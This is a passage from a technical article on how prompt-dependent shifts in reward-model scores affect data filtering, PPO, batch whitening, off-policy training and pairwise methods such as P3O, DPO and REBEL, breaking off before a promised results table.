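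The raw levels were useful but far from accurate. Most of the raw scores' shortfall from perfect selection, 0.36 to 0.48 points, came from taking too many responses to some prompts and too few to others. Errors in ranking responses to the same prompt accounted for only 0.04 to 0.06 points. The levels also transferred poorly between datasets. A score threshold that kept 30 per cent of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26 to 35 per cent of those in the other half. For five of the six models, however, it kept 46 to 60 per cent of the responses in HelpSteer2.

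### Training with correct, permuted or missing averages

Released reward models differ in many ways at once, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained their own. They started from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and used HelpSteer ratings as targets. For a prompt with n responses, the average squared error between rewards r and ratings h splits into two parts:

(1/n) Σ (r_j − h_j)² = (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²,

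where e_j = r_j − h_j and a bar denotes an average over the prompt's responses. A prompt shift doesn't affect the first part, which concerns only differences between responses. The second part ties the prompt's level to its average rating.

One version of the training used both parts. Another gave each prompt the average rating of a different, randomly assigned prompt. The last dropped the second part, so the level was undetermined, as it is under the Bradley-Terry loss. Everything else was the same, including the data, the number of updates and the five random seeds. The table gives the results on 1,123 held-out prompts, with the top 30 per cent kept as before. Within-prompt accuracy is the proportion of response pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the ratings.

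| Model size | Average ratings in training | Within-prompt accuracy | Helpfulness of selected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | correct | 0.753 | 3.35 |
| 1.7 billion | permuted | 0.747 | 3.23 |
| 1.7 billion | omitted | 0.761 | 3.23 |
| 0.6 billion | correct | 0.734 | 3.30 |
| 0.6 billion | permuted | 0.737 | 3.18 |
| 0.6 billion | omitted | 0.742 | 3.20 |

At both sizes, the model without average ratings ranked responses to the same prompt best, but its selections were about 0.1 points worse than those of the model with correct averages, which was ahead for every seed. A developer who chose between these models by within-prompt accuracy, which standard reward-model benchmarks measure, would pick the wrong one for filtering data.

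A second experiment, on 6,667 preference pairs from HelpSteer2, included a Bradley-Terry model. At 1.7 billion parameters, its selections were 0.18 points worse than those of the model with correct averages. This comparison is less controlled because the Bradley-Terry model used different training settings.

The same experiment gives the most direct evidence that a level can be informative even when the training loss does not constrain it. Centering the scores of the models trained without average ratings lowered the quality of their selections by 0.16 points, so their levels had been useful. Centering also lowered selection quality for the released models, by 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three trained on pairwise preferences and by 0.07 to 0.15 points for the three trained on ratings.

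It is still unclear whether better selection produces a better language model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used DPO to fine-tune one copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on data filtered by raw scores and another on data filtered by centered scores. The two filters chose quite different data, but each fine-tuned model won only 50 to 51 per cent of comparisons with the starting model, and neither of two language-model judges preferred one fine-tuned model over the other. The test was too weak to show that the filters are equally good. In one version, the judges gave the same verdict on no more than 27 per cent of prompts when the two responses swapped places. The evidence on selection is also limited because the main test used only 378 prompts and the matched training used only small models.

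### Agreement between prompts and within them

A scorer can also have the opposite weakness and judge prompts better than it judges the responses to each one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied the language model GPT-5, which scored responses from 0 to 100 according to written instructions. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare language models. Each prompt had four candidate responses, and each response had a reference quality score.

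Across all responses, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. After subtracting each prompt's average from both, the correlation was 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74 per cent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 per cent of the variance in the reference scores, so agreement about responses to the same prompt contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47. Agreement about prompt averages contributed the rest.

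Choosing the best of four responses to a prompt depends only on the within-prompt part. The judge picked the best one 31.6 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for random choice. Its choices brought 21 per cent of the improvement in quality that perfect choices would have. Landesberg found the same gap between overall and within-prompt correlation for five other judges, although the best of them reached 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts.

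Part of the weakness came from the scoring format. The judge used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the response pairs were tied. When it compared two responses directly, it got 61 per cent of the possible improvement instead of 21 per cent. Landesberg tested only selection with a fixed judge and extended the argument to reinforcement learning by analogy.

### Whether the level is noise

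Wu and colleagues conclude from the ambiguity in the Bradley-Terry loss that rewards shouldn't be used to compare responses to different prompts, because adding a suitable constant to every reward for one prompt can reverse any such comparison. They describe this shift as noise that an ideal algorithm would filter out, and they propose a training method that does so. The problem comes from how developers collect the data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt.

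Wu and colleagues argue that comparisons can't rule out levels that are pure nonsense, whereas the *Poolwise* results are about the particular reward function that training produces. Gradient descent on a pretrained language model doesn't select at random among the reward functions that fit the comparisons equally well, and on HelpSteer the resulting levels carried information about quality. Nothing in the loss ensured this, and neither the loss nor the within-prompt accuracy would have shown if the levels were uninformative. Checking them requires ratings or other outside evidence, and the check on Reddit posts had a poor result.

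An accurate level shows how good the responses to a prompt are on average, but not which of them a policy should make more probable. On HelpSteer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found correlations with the plain human ratings of 0.39 to 0.54 for raw scores and only 0.31 to 0.40 for centered scores. When each rating was measured relative to the other responses to the same prompt, the order reversed, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.31 for raw scores and 0.42 to 0.56 for centered scores. A policy update depends on how the responses to the same prompt compare, so reinforcement learning should subtract even an informative level.

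## How can an added amount mislead the optimiser if it leaves the best policy unchanged?

Adding c(x) to the reward adds c(x) × ∇ log π(y | x) to the update from each sampled response. This extra term averages to zero over the policy's own responses, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. Subtracting a baseline of b is the same as adding a prompt shift of −b.

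In the running example, the policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the gradient of log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Adding 10 to both rewards adds 5 to the update from A and subtracts 5 from the update from B, and these changes cancel on average.

The argument applies to updates that are proportional to the reward and averaged over many samples from the current policy. Real training departs from all three conditions, and each departure lets the added amount affect what the policy learns.

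### Noise from single samples

The table below shows how the shift changes the updates in the example when there is no baseline. The shift in the last row, −0.5, happens to be the negative of the ideal baseline.

| Rewards of A and B | Update from A | Update from B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 11 and 10 | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

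With rewards of 11 and 10, sampling B raises B's probability, even though B is the worse response. The standard deviation of the update is 21 times as large as with rewards of 1 and 0, so estimating the average update equally precisely takes 21², or 441, times as many samples. A batch of 100 samples moves the policy towards B 31 per cent of the time and a batch of 1,000 does so 7 per cent of the time, whereas no batch does so with the original rewards.

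These errors can compound. Suppose training takes one sample at a time and changes θ by a tenth of each update. If the first sample is B, the shifted reward lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.38, so B is more likely than A to be sampled next. The first three samples are all B 22 per cent of the time, which lowers the probability of A to 0.24. With the original rewards, three samples of B would not change the policy. After those three samples with the shifted rewards, the average update still raises the probability of A, but it has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.18.

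One network answers every prompt, so noise from a prompt with a large shift also disturbs the responses to other prompts. The optimiser can also shrink the useful part of the update. Language-model training normally uses an optimiser such as Adam, which divides each parameter's update by the typical size (root mean square) of its recent gradients. In the example, that size rises from 0.35 to 5.26, so the average step towards A becomes about 15 times smaller.

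Developers also commonly limit the length of the gradient. If the limit were 1 and each batch contained one response, the updates of 5.5 and −5 would become 1 and −1. Their average would be zero, so the policy would no longer learn that A is better. Clipping the rewards themselves can have a similar effect. If scores were limited to between −5 and 5, rewards of 11 and 10 would both become 5. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), a study of PPO's implementation, found the best clipping bound hard to determine in a limited number of trials and recommended a loose one.

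### Shift-invariant algorithms

Wu and colleagues require an algorithm to be shift-invariant, which means that, for a fixed set of prompts and responses, it makes the same policy update under either of two equivalent rewards. REINFORCE without a baseline has the same average update under both rewards in the example, but it isn't shift-invariant because the update from each individual sample differs.

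Their Theorem 2 states that PPO isn't shift-invariant either, given the same initial critic for both rewards. The proof uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the method by which PPO usually turns one reward at the end of a response into an advantage for each token. Number the tokens from 1 to T, and let s_t be the prompt and all tokens before token t. GAE first computes a residual for each token,

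δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward at that token, V is the critic's prediction, γ is the discount factor, and the prediction after the final token is 0. The residual measures how much better things look after the token than before it. The advantage combines this residual with the later ones:

Adv_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + … + (γλ)^(T−t) δ_T.

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. A lower value gives less weight to distant residuals and relies more on the critic.

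The reward model's score arrives at the final token, so with the critic held fixed, a shift of c changes only δ_T. The advantage of token t therefore changes by

(γλ)^(T−t) × c,

where T − t is the number of steps left. Wu and colleagues print the exponent as T − t + 1, in a sum that ends at δ_{T−1}, so their exponent doesn't fit their own numbering of the tokens. Their conclusion doesn't depend on this detail, since a suitable c can still change the advantage by any amount.

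Lambert reports that virtually all RLHF implementations set γ to 1. With λ at 0.95, a shift of 10 adds the following amounts:

- 10 at the final token;
- 6.0 at the token 10 steps before it;
- 0.77, or 7.7 per cent of the shift, at 50 steps;
- 0.06 at 100 steps.

### How the shift changes the side on which PPO clips

Suppose the critic has learned the original rewards of 1 and 0 exactly, and the first token reveals whether the response will be A or B. The critic predicts 0.5 before the first token, then 1 if the response is A and 0 if it is B. The first token has an advantage of 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and every later token has an advantage of zero.

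When the shift of 10 is added without changing the critic, B's first token gets a positive advantage instead of a negative one. If both responses are 51 tokens long, the first token is 50 steps from the end, and its advantage becomes 1.27 for A and 0.27 for B. Without the shift, PPO with ε at 0.2 would have lowered the probability of B's first token until it fell below 0.4. With the shift, PPO raises that probability until it passes 0.6, because clipping takes effect for a positive advantage only when the probability ratio exceeds 1 + ε. B's later tokens also receive positive advantages, which grow to 10 at the last token.

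In this case the average update for the first token is still correct, because the shift adds 0.77 to both advantages. But that depends on the two responses having the same length. Suppose A has 101 tokens and B has 21. The first-token advantages are then 0.5 + 0.06 = 0.56 for A and −0.5 + 3.58 = 3.08 for B. The average update is

0.5 × 0.56 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 3.08 × (−0.5) = −0.63,

compared with 0.25 for the original rewards. On average, PPO would now move towards the worse response.

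The argument that the shift leaves the average update unchanged fails here because the amount added to a token's advantage depends on how many tokens follow, which the choice of token affects. A positive shift that the critic hasn't learned therefore favours short responses, and a negative one favours long responses. Setting λ to 1 avoids this bias. *TPPO* (2026), a paper on PPO for reasoning, considers this setting, in which the advantage reduces to the final reward minus the critic's prediction. Every token's advantage then includes the full shift, which cancels on average but makes individual updates noisier.

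### A critic that has learned the shift

The PPO analysis so far assumes that the critic's predictions haven't adjusted to the shift. If they also rise by c at every point in the response, and γ is 1, the shift cancels out of every residual. Each residual before the last gains c from the next prediction and loses c from the current one. The last residual gains c from the reward and loses c from the current prediction. The advantages, which are computed from the residuals, are therefore the same as before.

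*PROMPTMINER* (2025), a paper on recovering the prompts behind generated images, proves a more general version in its appendix. PPO with GAE makes identical updates if the rewards are shaped with a potential Φ and the critic's values change by −Φ. When γ is 1, a prompt shift of c is the case where Φ is −c for every unfinished response and 0 for a finished one.

The effect of the shift therefore depends on how quickly and accurately the critic learns it. Theorem 2 assumes that both runs start with the same critic, but developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model. If two equivalent reward models differ only by 10 in their output bias, their copied critics also differ by 10 at every token. The theorem's assumption then doesn't hold, and PPO's updates are identical in both runs from the first step.

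A shift that comes from the network's internal features may not carry over exactly to the critic. The Bradley-Terry loss trains the reward model's output only at the final token of a response, whereas the critic needs accurate predictions at every token. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained seven ordinary reward models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters and compared their outputs halfway through pairs of responses. These outputs identified the better response 48 to 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

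Their outputs at earlier tokens also lay far from the final score, with a root-mean-square difference of 1.4 to 4.5 points. Even a perfect critic would show some difference, because the rest of the response is still unknown. But when Nikulkov added loss terms that train each intermediate output to predict the later ones, the difference fell to between 0.6 and 1.8 points, and accuracy at the final token hardly changed. A critic copied from an ordinary reward model can therefore start with large errors, even if that model's final scores contain the full shift.

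### Evidence on critic error

Nikulkov also ran PPO with critics copied from each kind of reward model. The critic copied from an ordinary reward model took 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate, while the one copied from a model with the extra loss terms was accurate from the first step. Freezing the policy for 25 steps to let the slower critic catch up gave clearly worse results than training the policy and critic together from the beginning.

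The early errors did little lasting damage in these runs. A language-model judge preferred the final policy trained with an ordinary reward model and critic in 34.3 per cent of comparisons, and the one trained with the new method in 33.7 per cent. The rest were ties or depended on the order of the responses. A version that used the new reward model as a frozen critic reached comparable reward scores with 26 per cent less KL divergence from the reference policy. A poor critic could explain this difference if it causes the policy to drift without earning more reward, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause or separate errors in a prompt's level from other errors.

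Critics can remain inaccurate for much longer. *VinePPO* (2024) compared the critic's predictions with ground-truth values during PPO training on reasoning problems. The critic often rated states that led to failure as good and states that led to success as bad. Its accuracy rose gradually from a low level to 65 per cent, and for most of training it did little better than chance at identifying the best next step. Its errors were larger at later steps in the reasoning. *VinePPO* suggests that the critic can rely on memory for early steps because they resemble the training data, while later steps are more varied.

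According to *TPPO*, critics also struggle to keep up because the expected reward changes as the policy improves. The prompt shift is easier to track because the reward model stays frozen during reinforcement learning, so the shift for a given prompt never changes. But the critic must predict it for prompts it hasn't seen. Hasanaliyev and colleagues' linear predictors captured only part of the variation in average reward on new prompts. A critic that starts from the reward model should do better, but any part of the prompt's reward level that it fails to predict stays in the advantage.

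No published experiment appears to have measured the effect by adding a known shift to a fixed reward model and repeating the same PPO run. Wu and colleagues compare different algorithms but don't vary the shift. A direct test could add the same constant to every prompt's rewards in one run and a different random amount for each prompt in another. If the shift causes harm mainly through the critic, the constant should do little harm once the critic has learned it, because one adjustment covers all prompts. The random amounts should do more harm, especially if the policy sees each prompt only once, because the critic can't predict them from the text.

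### Whitening across a batch

Many implementations whiten the rewards or advantages in each batch by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This removes a shift shared by all prompts, so rewards of 11, 10, 11 and 10 give the same result as 1, 0, 1 and 0. It doesn't remove shifts that differ between prompts.

Take two prompts, each with one response of reward 1 and one of reward 0. The batch mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so whitening gives 1 and −1 for each prompt. Now shift the first prompt by +5 and the second by −5:

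| | Prompt 1, better | Prompt 1, worse | Prompt 2, better | Prompt 2, worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whitened | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Shifted reward | 6 | 5 | −4 | −5 |
| Shifted, then whitened | 1.09 | 0.90 | −0.90 | −1.09 |

The mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation rises to 5.02, so the whitened gap between the two responses to each prompt falls from 2 to 0.2. If training uses the whitened rewards directly as advantages, it makes both responses to the first prompt more probable and both responses to the second less probable, including the better one.

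How much signal is lost depends on the share of score variance that lies between prompts. Whitening multiplies the gaps within a prompt by √(1 − share), relative to whitening scores with no differences between prompts. In the example the share is 0.99, so the factor is 0.1. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured shares of 0.34 to 0.65 in reward models, which give factors of 0.81 to 0.59. A higher learning rate could make up for this much milder loss, but it would also amplify the part of the update that comes from differences between prompts.

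The effect of whitening depends on whether it comes before or after the critic subtracts its prediction for each prompt. If it comes after, and the predictions are accurate, differences between prompts don't add to the standard deviation, so they don't shrink the gaps between responses to the same prompt. If whitening comes first, the critic can still remove each prompt's level later, but it can't restore the gaps to their original size.

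*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes an option in an early implementation that divides the rewards' deviations from their mean by the standard deviation, then adds the original mean back. Even a constant added to every reward therefore remains. For example, rewards of 11, 10, 11 and 10 become 11.5, 9.5, 11.5 and 9.5, and the critic still has to learn the mean of 10.5.

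### Reward scaling and the KL weight

Dividing the rewards by their spread can also change how strongly the KL penalty constrains the policy. Halving the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, the penalty's weight. So if developers divide the reward model's score by a standard deviation σ and then subtract the usual penalty, the effective KL weight relative to the original rewards is βσ.

In the whitening example with β = 1, this weight is 0.5 for the original rewards and 5.02 for the shifted ones. With equal reference probabilities, the probability that the best policy gives the better response falls from 0.88 to 0.55.

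After whitening, the prompt shift does change the best policy. The proof that equivalent rewards have the same best policy applies to the rewards that enter the objective, and the two sets of whitened rewards have different gaps within each prompt, so they are no longer equivalent. Even prompts with no shift are affected, because all prompts in the batch share one standard deviation. If the standard deviation is recomputed for each batch, the effective KL weight also varies with the mix of prompts in the batch.

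If the scaling instead covers the score and the penalty together, both shrink by the same factor, so the effective KL weight stays at β, although the size of the updates still changes. Two implementations with the same β, both described as using "reward normalisation", can therefore train towards different policies.

In practice, reward scaling may make less difference than this suggests. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* found that PPO followed similar training patterns with and without it, contrary to earlier findings that scaling helped. But the paper compared scaling methods on the same reward model, so its results can't show what would happen if reward levels differed more between prompts.

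### Samples from a different policy

The shift cancels out of the average update only if the samples come from the current policy. Training often uses other samples, because PPO takes several steps on each batch and developers reuse old responses or run generation and training on separate machines. Lambert notes that keeping generation and training exactly in step slows training substantially and is technically impossible anyway. Training on samples from a different policy is called off-policy, and the policy that generated them is the behaviour policy.

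In the example, let the current policy give A and B a probability of 0.5 each, but let the data contain A 90 per cent of the time. Without any correction, the average update for rewards of 1 and 0 is 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 × (−0.5) = 0.45. A shift of 10 adds

10 × (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5) = 4.

This time the added amount is a bias, so taking more samples wouldn't remove it. Its direction depends on the data and on the sign of the shift, as these average updates show:

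| Share of A in the data | Rewards 1 and 0 | Rewards 11 and 10 | Rewards −9 and −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90 per cent | 0.45 | 4.45 | −3.55 |
| 10 per cent | 0.05 | −3.95 | 4.05 |

A positive shift pushes the policy towards whichever response is more common in the data, and a negative shift pushes it away. If A makes up 10 per cent of the data and the rewards are 11 and 10, the policy settles at a probability of 0.11 for A, so it copies the data almost exactly. With the original rewards, training on the same data would keep raising A's probability towards 1.

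Negative shifts can do more harm. If A makes up 90 per cent of the data and the rewards are −9 for A and −10 for B, the policy moves away from A until it almost always answers B. A real language model can produce countless responses that the data don't contain, so making the common responses less likely can raise the probability of text that nobody has scored.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) studies the dangers of negative rewards in this setting. In its tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned with plain REINFORCE became substantially less accurate as training became more off-policy, and one fine-tuned with PPO stopped improving. As Lambert describes the paper's proposed method, it makes no correction for the change of policy when a reward is positive, but when a reward is negative it weights the response by a probability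 ratio limited to between 0 and 1. With a learned reward model, an amount added to every reward for a prompt could change the sign of a response's reward and therefore how the method treats it, so the method needs a sensible zero point for each prompt.

### Correcting the samples with weights

The standard correction is importance sampling, which weights each sample by a probability ratio like PPO's ρ. When 90 per cent of the samples are A, the weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B. The average update returns to 0.25 for both versions of the rewards, so the shift cancels again. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) states more generally that samples from another policy give a biased gradient estimate without such a correction.

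But the weights increase the noise. With rewards of 11 and 10, a sample of A now gives an update of 3.06 and a sample of B gives −25. The updates have a standard deviation of 8.4, compared with 0.08 for rewards of 1 and 0. For a response of many tokens, the weight is a product of one ratio per token, and its variance typically grows exponentially with length.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains that algorithms therefore limit or normalise the weights, accepting some bias in return for stability. This restores part of the shift's effect. In the example, capping the weights at 2 lowers the weight for B from 5 to 2. The average update with rewards of 11 and 10 then becomes 0.9 × 3.06 − 0.1 × 2 × 10 × 0.5 = 1.75 instead of 0.25. With rewards of 1 and 0, the cap does not change the average, because samples of B contribute nothing.

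### Baselines in off-policy training

When samples come from the current policy, a poor baseline only reduces the precision of the updates. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) show in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that the baseline must meet stricter conditions in off-policy training. They examine when the best policy is a stationary point, meaning that the average update there is zero. If it isn't, training moves away from the best policy even after reaching it.

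For a broad class of updates, they prove that this requires either weighting each complete response by its probability ratio, which adds noise, or using a KL penalty with a particular baseline, the optimal soft value. For a prompt x, this value is β log Z(x), which Rafailov and colleagues' normalising operator subtracts.

The example shows why the second option works. With rewards of 1 and 0, equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.73. Subtracting the penalty terms leaves rewards of 1 − 0.38 = 0.62 for A and 0 + 0.62 = 0.62 for B. Both equal β log Z. With 0.62 as the baseline, both advantages are zero, so every update is zero whichever responses the data contain.

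A shift of 10 raises the optimal soft value to 10.62. If the baseline stays at 0.62, both advantages are 10. With samples from the best policy itself, the average update would still be zero. With data that contain A 90 per cent of the time, it is

10 × (0.9 × 0.27 − 0.1 × 0.73) = 1.7,

and training pushes the policy past its optimum. Off-policy, the baseline has to contain the whole prompt shift for the result to be right.

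Cao and colleagues' baseline is the average penalised reward of the data's responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every reward raises the baseline by 10 too. *Trinity-RFT* (2025), which describes a software framework for fine-tuning, had already reached a similar conclusion. It reports that the ordinary policy gradient with such a group average as its baseline can, surprisingly, be a workable direction off-policy, and that exploratory experiments supported this.

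Developers may still want to move the baseline on purpose. Cao and colleagues prove that a constant shift in the baseline can implement pessimism, which means caution about responses that the data cover poorly. With the right baseline but no pessimism, their guarantee requires data that cover every policy under consideration, whereas pessimism guarantees that the trained policy will do about as well as any single policy that the data cover. As in the earlier example, lowering the baseline has the same effect as a positive prompt shift and draws the policy towards the responses in the data. A prompt shift that isn't removed would change this caution by a different amount for each prompt, and a negative one would push the policy away from the responses that the data cover best.

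## How do methods that compare two responses cancel the added amount?

A critic has to learn each prompt's reward level, and any part it has not learned stays in the advantage. The score of a second response to the same prompt can serve as a baseline that already includes the prompt's whole shift. Subtracting it from the first response's score removes the shift and leaves only the difference between the two responses. Wu and colleagues built an algorithm, Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), on this difference.

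### Deriving the pairwise update

For one prompt, the gradient of the expected reward is the sum of r(y) × ∇π(y) over all responses. Wu and colleagues start by subtracting the policy's expected reward as a baseline. That baseline is the sum of π(y2) × r(y2) over all responses y2. Since the probabilities add up to 1, r(y1) can also be written as the sum of π(y2) × r(y1). The gradient becomes

Σ Σ π(y2) × (r(y1) − r(y2)) × ∇π(y1),

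where the sums run over every y1 and every y2. Because ∇π(y1) equals π(y1) × ∇ log π(y1), this is an average over pairs of responses that the policy samples independently:

gradient = average of (r(y1) − r(y2)) × ∇ log π(y1).

The second sample's reward replaces the expected reward. A single reward is a poor estimate of the expected reward, but it is right on average and doesn't depend on y1, so the average update stays correct.

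This formula uses y2 only as a baseline. Either response could have come first, so Wu and colleagues swap the two and average the results, which lets both contribute to the update:

gradient = average of ½ × (r(y1) − r(y2)) × (∇ log π(y1) − ∇ log π(y2)).

If an earlier version of the policy generated the samples, each pair also needs the weight ρ(y1) × ρ(y2), where ρ is the probability ratio from PPO, computed for the complete response.

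In the running example, the gradient of log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. A pair with one A and one B, in either order, gives an update of ½ × 1 × 1 = 0.5, which is half the reward difference times the gradient difference. A pair of identical responses gives 0. Half of all pairs are mixed, so the average update is 0.25, the true slope. Rewards of 11 and 10 give the same update for every pair because they still differ by 1.

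The pairwise updates have a standard deviation of 0.25 at any reward level. Averaging two single-sample updates without a baseline gives a standard deviation of 0.18 for rewards of 1 and 0, but 3.71 for rewards of 11 and 10. A pairwise update can therefore be noisier than this average, but its noise doesn't depend on the amount added to the prompt's rewards.

Comparing pairs also removes the bias that a shift causes in off-policy training. If 90 per cent of the samples are A and no importance weights are used, 18 per cent of pairs are mixed and the average update is 0.09. This is smaller than the correct value of 0.25, but it points towards the better response whatever the shift. Importance weights restore the average to 0.25, although multiplying two ratios makes the updates for long responses even noisier.

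P3O subtracts the KL penalty from each reward before taking the difference. The penalty has to be each response's own β(log π − log π_ref), because the average KL divergence for the prompt is the same for both responses and would cancel, just as an amount added to every reward for that prompt does.

With the penalty included, the second response also meets the condition that Cao and colleagues found for off-policy baselines. At the best policy, A and B have equal penalised rewards, so every pair gives an update of zero, no matter which policy generated the pair.

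### Clipping separately or jointly

Wu and colleagues add PPO's clipping in two ways. Separate clipping treats each response much as PPO does. The advantage of y1 is (r(y1) − r(y2)) × ρ(y2), held constant while the gradient is taken, and the objective for y1 is

min(ρ(y1) × advantage, clip(ρ(y1), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage).

The objective for y2 has the same form with the roles reversed, and the algorithm averages the two.

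Joint clipping limits the relative probability of the two responses. Let d be log π(y1) − log π(y2), let d_old be its value when the policy generated the samples, and let w be (r(y1) − r(y2)) × ρ(y1) × ρ(y2), again held constant. The objective is

min(w × d, w × clip(d, d_old − ε, d_old + ε)).

When ε is 0.2, a mixed pair in the example stops contributing under separate clipping once the probability of A passes 0.6. Under joint clipping, the pair stops contributing when d reaches 0.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.55 for A.

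Both versions are shift-invariant because the clipping bounds depend only on probabilities, and the sign of r(y1) − r(y2) determines which bound applies. In PPO, a shift that the critic hadn't learned could turn B's negative advantage positive. The invariance depends on taking the difference first, since clipping the scores beforehand could still erase the gap between them.

### The 2023 experiments

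In 2023, Wu and colleagues tested P3O on summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with a policy of 6 billion parameters, and on answering queries from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, with policies of 1 and 6 billion parameters. A 6-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses in both tasks. The researchers compared P3O with methods including PPO and an online form of DPO that uses the same reward model.

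All three methods used the learning rate that worked best for PPO. PPO's batch size was doubled so that every method trained on the same number of responses, but this meant P3O and online DPO trained on half as many prompts as PPO. If anything, these choices favour PPO.

The table shows the results on HH for the checkpoints with the highest reward.

| Method | Average reward | KL divergence from the supervised model | Tokens per response |
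|---|---|---|---|
| P3O, joint clipping | −0.302 | 9.83 | 80 |
| Online DPO | −0.298 | 12.01 | 89 |
| PPO | −0.613 | 7.02 | 109 |
| Supervised model | −1.195 | 0 | 113 |

The minus signs have no meaning, but the differences between methods do, as long as the methods answer the same prompts.

With GPT-4 as judge, P3O beat PPO in 57.0 per cent of comparisons and the supervised model in 69.3 per cent. Online DPO won 45.4 per cent of its comparisons with P3O, although the two had almost the same reward. Wu and colleagues suggest that online DPO's larger KL divergence may have made its text worse.

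PPO's reward in the table is lower partly because its policy changed less during training. Wu and colleagues therefore also plotted reward against KL divergence during training. On HH, P3O reached a higher reward than PPO at the same divergence for both policy sizes. On TL;DR, P3O with joint clipping diverged less than the other methods while reaching almost the same peak reward. Online DPO needed 25 per cent more divergence than P3O to reach the same reward.

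These results can't be credited to shift invariance alone. P3O also drops the critic and generalised advantage estimation, and it updates whole responses instead of individual tokens, any of which could have helped. Online DPO is also shift-invariant but had a worse trade-off than P3O, so the form of the update matters too.

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* that updating whole responses, as P3O and DPO do, makes it hard to tell which tokens earned the reward and means the methods learn less from each sample. P3O gives every token of the better response the same credit, including any mistakes.

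### DPO with and without a reward model

DPO reaches a similar update by a different route. Rafailov and colleagues take their expression for the reward, β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x), and substitute it into the Bradley-Terry loss, where β log Z(x) cancels. The result is a loss for the language model itself:

loss = −log sigmoid(m), where m = β log(π(y+)/π_ref(y+)) − β log(π(y−)/π_ref(y−)).

The original method is offline, meaning that it trains on a fixed set of comparisons. It has no separate reward model that could introduce a prompt shift.

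Online DPO uses a reward model to label new responses. The policy generates y1 and y2, and the algorithm marks y1 as the preferred response with probability

p = sigmoid(r(y1) − r(y2)).

It then applies the DPO loss to the labelled pair. The reward affects training only through p, which is 0.73 whether the two rewards are 1 and 0 or 11 and 10. Two runs with equivalent rewards and the same random numbers therefore make the same updates.

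Wu and colleagues also describe a version without random labels, which averages the loss over both possible labels, weighted by their known probabilities. If m is now the margin of y1 over y2, the derivative of this loss with respect to m is sigmoid(m) − p. In the example with β = 1, m starts at 0 and the derivative is 0.50 − 0.73 = −0.23, so training raises A's probability relative to B's. The derivative reaches zero when m equals the reward gap of 1, where the policy gives A a probability of 0.73, as the best policy does.

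Every DPO update is a multiple of ∇ log π(y1) − ∇ log π(y2), so it has the same direction as a P3O update from that pair, but the step size differs. P3O's step is proportional to the gap in penalised reward, whereas DPO's depends on how far the policy is from reproducing the label. Wu and colleagues suspect that this difference explains online DPO's larger KL divergence, because DPO moves towards a target policy without any guarantee that each step improves the balance between reward and penalty.

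### Regressing reward differences

The label probability flattens large gaps. A gap of 3 gives 0.95 and a gap of 6 gives 0.998, so online DPO can barely distinguish them from a limited number of labels. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, fit the gap directly instead. Training proceeds in rounds. If π_t is the policy at the start of a round, the algorithm chooses the next policy π to minimise the sum, over pairs of responses to the same prompt, of

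[ (1/η) × (log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_t(y′))) − (r(y) − r(y′)) ]².

The current policy generates y. The other response can also come from the current policy, or from a fixed dataset. The setting η controls how far the policy moves in each round.

The derivation begins with the objective of maximising expected reward minus (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π_t). This is the usual objective with 1/η in place of β and the latest policy as the reference. Its solution satisfies

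r(x, y) = (1/η) × (log Z(x) + log(π(y)/π_t(y))).

The squared error between the two sides would be a natural loss, but Z(x) is impractical to compute. Gao and colleagues therefore take the difference between two responses to the same prompt, which cancels both Z(x) and any shift in the reward that depends only on the prompt.

If the fit is perfect for every pair, the log-probability ratio divided by η differs from the reward only by an amount that is the same for every response to a prompt, so the new policy exactly solves the objective. In the example with η = 1, the first round raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.73. The second round measures the penalty from this new policy and raises the probability to 0.88. The objective therefore limits how far the policy moves in each round, but doesn't hold it to where it started.

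Gao and colleagues compared the methods on TL;DR, using reward models of the same size as the policies. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones. In the table, "Iterative DPO" is their implementation of online DPO, with labels based on reward differences.

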